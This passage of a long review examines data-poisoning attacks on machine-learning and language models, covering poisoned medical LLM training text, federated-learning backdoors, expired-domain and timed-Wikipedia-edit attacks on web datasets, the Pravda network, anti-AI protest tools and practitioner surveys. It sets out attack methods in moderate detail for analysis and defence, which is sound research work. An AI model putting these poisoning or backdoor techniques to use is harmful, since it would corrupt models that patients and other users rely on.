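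The false doses in that attack were as far from the true ones as the range allowed, which made them easy to separate from genuine doses. An attacker who expected iTrim could choose more moderate doses. Each false record would then do less harm, but iTrim would lack the sudden improvement in fit that it uses to determine where to stop.

Huber regression also looks less reliable in the earlier study, where Jagielski and colleagues found that it was not consistently effective against the optimised attacks and sometimes made the error worse. One likely reason is that it limits the influence of extreme doses but not of extreme patient details, and the optimised attack could change both. Resistance to one poisoning attack is thus weak evidence of resistance to another, even on the same dataset.

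### False medical claims in training text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public dataset of the kind of text that developers collect from the internet, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they matched clean models on standard medical benchmarks.

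That small share is still a fair amount of text. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or about 600 documents as long as those Souly and colleagues used for their backdoors.

The attack has no trigger, so accurate training text about the same drug counteracts a false claim. An attacker might therefore have more success targeting an obscure treatment that the training data barely cover.

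NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, says more cautiously that such models could compromise patient safety. The experiment was a simulation that measured the models' output.

The internet already contains many medical errors made in good faith, and a model would learn them the same way as planted ones. These errors can also be systematic, because people copy them from one another.

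In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) studied the narrower case of attacks on BioGPT, a language model for biomedical text. They tested the original model and a version fine-tuned on 65,000 de-identified clinical notes about breast cancer from the Mayo Clinic.

To make the poisoned data, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo to answer medical questions and include a particular term in each answer, such as the name of an unsuitable drug. They then fine-tuned BioGPT on these answers. When they asked the poisoned model which drug treats diarrhoea during breast cancer treatment, it recommended mesna instead of the correct drug, loperamide, and gave a plausible-sounding explanation.

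Das and colleagues call the inserted term a trigger word, but it appears in the model's answer and need not appear in the question. By the definitions used so far, the attack is targeted but has no backdoor. Their other attack is model poisoning because it edits the model's parameters directly.

The poisoned models used the planted terms much more often than the clean ones did. Das and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the two barely differed on standard measures of text quality. The fine-tuned model's coherence score rose from 0.56 to 0.59 after poisoning, but its score for word overlap with the correct answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73. They don't state how many poisoned examples they used, so the result can't be compared with the effect of the same number of random errors.

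*Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* varies the share of poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the share rose, while scores on medical benchmarks stayed about level. Those benchmarks test general medical knowledge, so a developer would also have to test the specific recommendations an attacker might want to change.

### Medical images and shared training

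Hospitals that can't pool their records may use federated learning. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central server, which combines them. This protects patients' records but prevents anyone from inspecting all the training data.

The method of combining the changes affects how much one dishonest hospital can alter the result. Suppose four hospitals report changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 for the same parameter. Without the last hospital, the average and the median would both be 1.0. With it, the average is 3.0 and the median is 1.05.

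*Secure yet fragile* tested backdoor attacks on several federated learning methods using three sets of medical images. With FedAvg, which averages the hospitals' models, the attack succeeded on up to 99.9% of triggered images in one dataset of tissue slides and 100% in another dataset. With FedPer, which lets each hospital keep part of the model to itself, the success rate was 0% on a set of organ scans, but FedPer was highly vulnerable on another dataset. The results depend so much on the training method and the images that a single success rate for "medical imaging" would mean little.

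*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* includes the median among its defences for a system that generates CT images from MRI scans. In the attack, a malicious hospital poisons its data by adding noise. A badly calibrated scanner could have much the same effect, and the median would limit its influence too.

Using a median can discard useful information when hospitals treat different patients. If only one of the four hospitals sees a certain rare disease, its honest update may look like the 9.0 in the example and have little effect on the median. *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats* notes that natural differences between participants also make malicious behaviour harder to detect. A stricter filter would help catch malicious updates but would discard more of the information from the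 unusual hospital.

*BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors in medical imaging models that developers adapt with only 32 images per class. The attacker poisons 5% of the images by adding a small patch and faint noise that changes no pixel by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. In a two-class task, 5% is about three of the 64 training images.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems regardless of dataset size, typically with success rates of 60% or more. They ran no attacks themselves, but reviewed 41 security studies and built eight scenarios from them, which they describe as threat models rather than documented incidents.

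For the range of 100 to 500, they cite five studies. Judging by the titles, all five are general research on language models and neural networks, not specifically on medicine. Their table of evidence also consists mainly of laboratory benchmarks, standard text and image collections, and simulations, with "some medical imaging datasets" listed for only one type of model. The claim about health care systems is therefore an extrapolation, although they write in the abstract that studies demonstrate it.

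The most recent of the five, by Souly and colleagues, doesn't fit the range well because 100 documents were too few in pretraining, while fewer than 100 examples were enough in fine-tuning. A few hundred is a reasonable order of magnitude for simple backdoors, but sometimes fewer are enough, and using that many doesn't guarantee success.

The type of attack is the more serious problem. Abtahi and colleagues open with a hypothetical radiology system that misses early lung cancers in certain demographic groups because an insider added about 250 poisoned images to a million. Patients from the targeted groups also appear in the clean data with correct labels, whereas a made-up trigger would not appear there.

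Suppose 5% of the million images show patients from that group, and 2% of those show early cancer. The dataset then contains 1,000 correctly labelled images of the cases the attacker wants the model to miss. If the attacker adds 250 similar images labelled "healthy", only 20% of the images of such cases will have the wrong label. If there were only 100 correctly labelled images, the 250 false ones would outnumber them. The attack's success therefore depends much more on the number of correctly labelled examples of the targeted cases than on the size of the whole dataset.

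A real network doesn't take a simple vote, and an attacker could craft images that have more influence than ordinary ones. But we can't assume that the number or the success rate from the backdoor studies applies to this scenario without an experiment, and Abtahi and colleagues don't cite one.

Their estimates of detection time, commonly 6 to 12 months and sometimes years, come from expert judgement. They rate their confidence as medium for five of the eight scenarios and low for the other three. One of the low-confidence scenarios involves paying 200 to 500 people to visit doctors with scripted symptoms, at a total cost of $20,000 to $200,000. They describe it as unprecedented.

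The main defence Abtahi and colleagues propose is to run several different models and investigate when their outputs differ more than usual for a particular group of patients. This could help if the models were trained on different data, but models trained on the same poisoned records might all give the same wrong answer. Abtahi and colleagues say nobody has yet validated the defence.

### From predictions to patients

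These experiments measure changes in predicted doses, written answers and image labels, not harm to patients. An error harms a patient only if someone acts on it and no later check catches it.

Warfarin treatment includes such a check, since doctors monitor how long the patient's blood takes to clot and adjust the dose if the result is outside the target range. A doctor might also question a prediction of 72 mg a week for a patient who would normally receive 30. The larger attack may therefore be easier to catch than the smaller one, which raised the average error from about 8.5 to 11 mg a week.

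Other uses offer fewer chances to notice an error. If a model wrongly clears a scan and nobody looks at it again, the patient may not be tested again until symptoms appear. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how often clinicians follow a model's advice, how often they catch its errors, and what happens to patients when they don't. The experiments measured none of these.

### American and European rules

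The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. According to Abtahi and colleagues, the FDA asks developers to plan for changes to a model and monitor its performance throughout its use, but its guidance focuses on gradual declines in performance rather than deliberate attacks. They cite FDA documents from 2017 to 2023.

In January 2025, the FDA published more specific draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It lists data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats and recommends that developers explain how they address such risks. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a draft has no effective date. Since 29 March 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and fixing security vulnerabilities. That requirement covers cybersecurity in general and does not mention poisoned training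 data.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act names data poisoning and requires developers of high-risk systems to take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to it. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need approval from an independent body. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing, and Article 15 indeed prescribes no particular test or poisoning budget. But they cite a web page from 2023, before the EU adopted the final text, and don't mention the duty in Article 15.

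The article requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". It is less clear how this applies to a technician who has permission to add records and adds false ones, which is the threat that most concerns Abtahi and colleagues.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission's original proposal set the later date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

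## Reported cases, access to data, and surveys of practitioners

In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to find a way to get them there. Some ways of poisoning data collected from the web are cheap, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used them to change a model.

### Buying part of an image dataset

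Large image datasets are often too big, or legally too risky, to distribute as files. Their publishers instead release a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and users download the images from the original sites. An image can therefore change after the publisher lists it and before a user downloads it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this gap.

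The attack uses expired domain names. When a site's owner stops paying for its domain, anyone can register it and serve new images from the old addresses, while the dataset keeps the original captions. Expired domains accounted for 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million, and 6.48% of those in PubFig, a 2010 dataset of faces. Only some of these domains were for sale, but $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images.

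This attack affects only people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They included a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset and at least half of that address's requests were for that dataset. They served no images, but by this strict count they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads.

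The researchers tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total to buy. The trained model gave the target image the label they wanted in 60% of cases. When they tried to make a safety filter flag a particular image as indecent, they succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Six of the datasets now come with a cryptographic hash of each image, a fingerprint that changes if the file does. A downloader can recompute the hash and discard any image that doesn't match. This stops the attack but also discards images that someone has only resized or compressed. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would therefore discard 1.8 million available images, more than half the original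 dataset. Three newer datasets came out without hashes, even though the attack was already public.

### Timed edits and planted comments

Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but many language models train on saved copies of the encyclopedia, not the live site. If an attacker edits an article just before Wikipedia copies it, the false text stays in that copy even if an editor removes it from the site minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

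The attacker needs to know when Wikipedia will copy a given article. English Wikipedia made copies on the 1st and 20th of each month and went through the articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could use past timing to predict when it would copy an article, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also found that about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. From these figures, they estimated that well-timed edits could get into the saved copies of 6.5% of articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

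The researchers made no edits themselves and took these figures from past edit records. The figures don't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or bans on abusive accounts, so an attacker would be unlikely to reach 6.5%. But a targeted attack might need only a few articles on one subject.

Copying the articles in random order would remove most of the attacker's advantage. Editors took an average of 2.5 hours to catch vandalism, so if the copying took 24 hours, only about 10% of the articles (2.5/24) would still contain a malicious edit when copied. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness. Carlini and colleagues report telling Wikipedia about the possible remedies, but don't report that it adopted them.

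Comment sections offer a less precise route. The 0.13% chance that Graf and colleagues calculated for a comment reaching a training set is the product of three measurements:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters = 0.13%

The sample came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text in many training sets. Graf and colleagues inserted their comments into stored copies of pages, so they did not test whether live sites would have blocked a bot. They also tried advertisements, but these did not work because the raw pages that Common Crawl stores do not contain the advertisements' text.

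### Spam filters and Tay

To confirm a poisoning case, an investigator needs evidence that someone tampered with the training data and that this changed the model's behavior. The public evidence for the best-known cases does not establish both.

| Case | Did it alter training data? | Did it change a trained model? |
|---|---|---|
| Spammers reported spam to Gmail as legitimate mail (2017–18) | They supplied false labels | Extent not public |
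| Users provoked abusive posts from Microsoft's chatbot Tay (2016) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Pro-Kremlin websites spread false claims that chatbots repeated (2025) | Their pages are in a public web archive | Not established |
| Protesters served corrupted pages to AI companies' crawlers (2025–26) | One page is in a published training set | Not tested |
| Labelling staff sabotaged their work (survey answer, 2022) | Yes, according to one respondent | Yes, according to the same respondent |

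Attackers can easily reach a spam filter's training data because users help label it. Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote in 2018 that advanced groups of spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". He described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Google receives these reports, so it was in a good position to recognise the false labels. But we can't infer from these attempts how much the filter changed or how much extra spam reached users.

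Writers often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a case of poisoning. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016, advertising that it would learn from conversation, and withdrew it within a day after it posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but didn't explain the vulnerability in its public apology. Users produced some of the offensive posts by telling the bot to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others came from a change in the model.

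### The Pravda network and the difference between training and search

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) audited chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and reported the results in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, they tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time.

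Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", meaning the pages a chatbot looks up while answering. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* cites the same audit but states that the material entered the training data. The 33% figure alone doesn't show this, because a chatbot with web search can repeat a page that was never in its training data. To distinguish retrieval from training, testers could switch off web search, or use a model whose training ended before the false story appeared.

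Later evidence makes the training route more plausible. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding content from the network in Common Crawl, along with further signs that language models had absorbed it. Developers who train on Common Crawl could have included these pages, unless their filters removed them. Even if a model had learned one of the false stories in training, the story would be difficult to attribute to the network in particular, because the network mostly copies material available elsewhere.

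Other reported cases appear to involve web search rather than training data. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published an invented article ranking himself first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Despite the title, they almost certainly got it through search, because developers don't normally retrain and release a large model within a day. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a group spreading false information got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies, which also appears to be a search case.

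A search company can stop a false answer by removing the source page from its results, but a model that has learned the claim may keep repeating it until someone retrains or corrects it. Counting search cases as training-data poisoning would make poisoning look more common and easier to fix than the evidence shows.

### Protest campaigns

Some opponents of AI have openly tried to corrupt training data. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported on Poison Fountain, a project whose organisers say they want "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Participating website owners forward requests from AI companies' crawlers (programs that collect web pages) to a service that generates faulty code and text.

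Other tools, such as Nepenthes and iocaine, mainly waste a crawler's time by leading it through an endless maze of meaningless pages. Alden (2026) writes in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that iocaine is also meant to make the collected text less useful, in the hope that collecting it will stop being worthwhile.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, traced the output of such tools from websites towards training sets. Three annotators first examined 322 samples of Poison Fountain's output and found errors in 68%, such as invented facts, misused programming functions and broken logic.

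They then looked for the output in Common Crawl. From January to June 2026, the archive stored 564 different documents from three sites disclosed on Reddit. Of these, 495 came from a Nepenthes maze, 55 from a maze built by a blogger, and 14 from Poison Fountain. The tools' developers ran all three sites. The archive had no record of the one independent Poison Fountain site that the researchers checked.

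Developers filter archived text before training, so Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's output through four public filtering procedures. A code filter that checks a program's form, but not whether it works, accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. However, that filter is designed for code from public repositories, so someone would have to upload the faulty code to one. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of Poison Fountain's text passed, depending on the procedure.

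Finally, they searched part of FineWeb, a published training set made from Common Crawl. They found one page from the Nepenthes maze among more than 443 million documents. FineWeb's data end in June 2025, before Poison Fountain began, so the set could not contain that project's output.

This is direct evidence that protest material can reach a training set, but Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on it. The material would probably have little effect at this scale. The 250 documents that planted a backdoor in earlier experiments all paired the same trigger with the same response. Poison Fountain's output contains many different errors on many subjects, and correct text on those subjects would counteract most of them. In that respect it resembles noise, even though its makers intend harm. A consistent error about a rarely discussed programming library might have more effect.

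### What practitioners fear and what they have met

Companies may tell researchers about incidents that they would not announce publicly. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports that Kumar and co-authors interviewed 28 organisations for a study published in 2020 and found that poisoning was the organisations' largest concern among attacks on machine learning. The interviews are a useful record of opinion at that time, but the organisations' concern is not evidence that poisoning happens.

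Grosse and colleagues used an anonymous questionnaire to ask 139 people, mostly machine-learning engineers, researchers and data scientists, about their experience of attacks as well as their fears. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented their AI systems at least once. When asked for details, most gave vague answers or described other security problems, such as data breaches or stolen computing power. Three described evasion, and two (1.4% of the sample) described poisoning.

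One of the two poisoning reports said only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described employees at a partner company who labelled training data. They felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which harmed the models. They needed no optimisation method or break-in, because their ordinary access let them alter labels.

A third respondent described an accident that resembled poisoning. A badly configured filter had made one family of malware so common in the training data that a new model performed worse than the old one. If the respondent's team had not found the filter problem, they might have reported an attack.

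Grosse and colleagues asked respondents which security problems worried them most before the questionnaire named any particular attack. Poisoning came up in seven answers, and conventional security problems such as access control came up in 35. Respondents who later explained why they considered poisoning irrelevant to their work most often said that outsiders could not reach their training data, but that would not stop their own labelling staff from tampering with it.

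The survey can't give a reliable rate of poisoning. The researchers recruited people largely through personal contacts and online communities, and a respondent's answer could cover any length of time. Nine answers contained too little detail to classify. If all nine had described poisoning, the share would have risen from 1.4% to 7.9%. Even in a random sample of this size, two cases would be compatible with a true share from about 0.2% to 5%.

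None of the public reports or survey answers covered here describes a confirmed poisoning of a hospital's model or a physical control system. Two survey respondents mentioned image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but Grosse and colleagues classed these as evasion, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them deliberately. Poisoning of such systems may still have happened without being confirmed in these sources.

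### Ordinary errors are much more common

Wrong labels, by contrast, are easy to find. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of labels are wrong across ten widely used test sets. An algorithm picked out suspicious labels and people checked them. The figure is a lower bound because the algorithm could have missed some errors. The rate in training sets may be different.

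Correcting these errors did not change how models ranked on the benchmarks. This is reassuring for anyone choosing a model by its average score, but it gives little information about rare groups. In the example of 1,000 patient records, independent errors at a rate of 3.3% would produce about twice as many wrong labels as the attacker did, but would almost certainly leave the prediction for the rare group unchanged.

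To weigh frequency against harm, let p be the chance of an attack on a model and q the chance of an ordinary error. The attack contributes more expected harm if:

p × harm from the attack > q × harm from the ordinary error

In the simplified warfarin calculation, the attack moved the average dose by 5.3 mg a week, and small typing errors typically moved it by 0.04 mg. If typing errors are certain to occur (q = 1), the attack is the larger risk once its probability exceeds 0.04/5.3, or about 0.75%.

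The comparison changes if the ordinary error is systematic. A software fault that filled in random doses moved the average by 2.4 mg, almost half as much as the attack. Such faults do more expected harm than attacks if they are more than about 2.2 times as likely. A hospital with unreliable software and tightly controlled records might reasonably worry about the software first.

Independent labeling errors almost never teach a model to respond to a secret trigger, so measured rates of label error are almost no help in estimating the risk of a backdoor. That risk depends on whether anyone has both access to the training data and a reason to plant one.

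### How much the shortage of cases tells us

In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk on the same research, Carlini (2023) observed that there were about 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no "real" attacks. This may be because few people try to poison training data or because victims don't notice.

The known cases somewhat favour the second explanation, because most would have been hard to miss. Tay's posts were public, Google could see spam reports arriving, and Poison Fountain's organisers announced what they were doing. A successful backdoor would have none of these features, so it could be missing from a list of known attacks.

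Defenders may also lack the means to look for poisoning. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) cites evidence that practitioners are not equipped to prevent, detect, or respond to attacks on their systems. Detection is difficult even for researchers who know what to look for. Carlini and colleagues searched for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison image datasets. In CC3M, they found one suspicious domain, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images, 45% of the total, had changed since the dataset's release. They examined a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains with changed images and found nothing malicious. An attack on 1,000 images would be easy to overlook among so many changes.

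A simple calculation shows how far poor detection could explain the silence. Suppose each attack has an independent 5% chance of becoming publicly known. Then the chance of hearing about none of them is 0.95ⁿ for n attacks:

- 60% for 10 attacks
- 8% for 50 attacks
- 0.6% for 100 attacks

Under this assumption, it would be unsurprising to see no reported cases after ten attacks, but seeing none would be strong evidence that there had not been 100. The 5% is invented, however, and the true figure surely differs between kinds of attack. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers accuracy, so a developer has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, even if they blame a faulty filter. The lack of reported cases is therefore better evidence that indiscriminate attacks are rare than that backdoors are.

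Attackers may also have easier options than poisoning training data. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim can publish a web page and have the chatbot find it through search within a day. To get the same result through training, they would have to get the page past the data filters, wait for a new model and hope that later training didn't remove the effect. This would explain why search cases are easier to find than training cases, even if few training attacks are hidden. The explanation applies less well to attackers who already have access to the data, such as the labelling staff in the survey, because changing the labels may be their easiest option.
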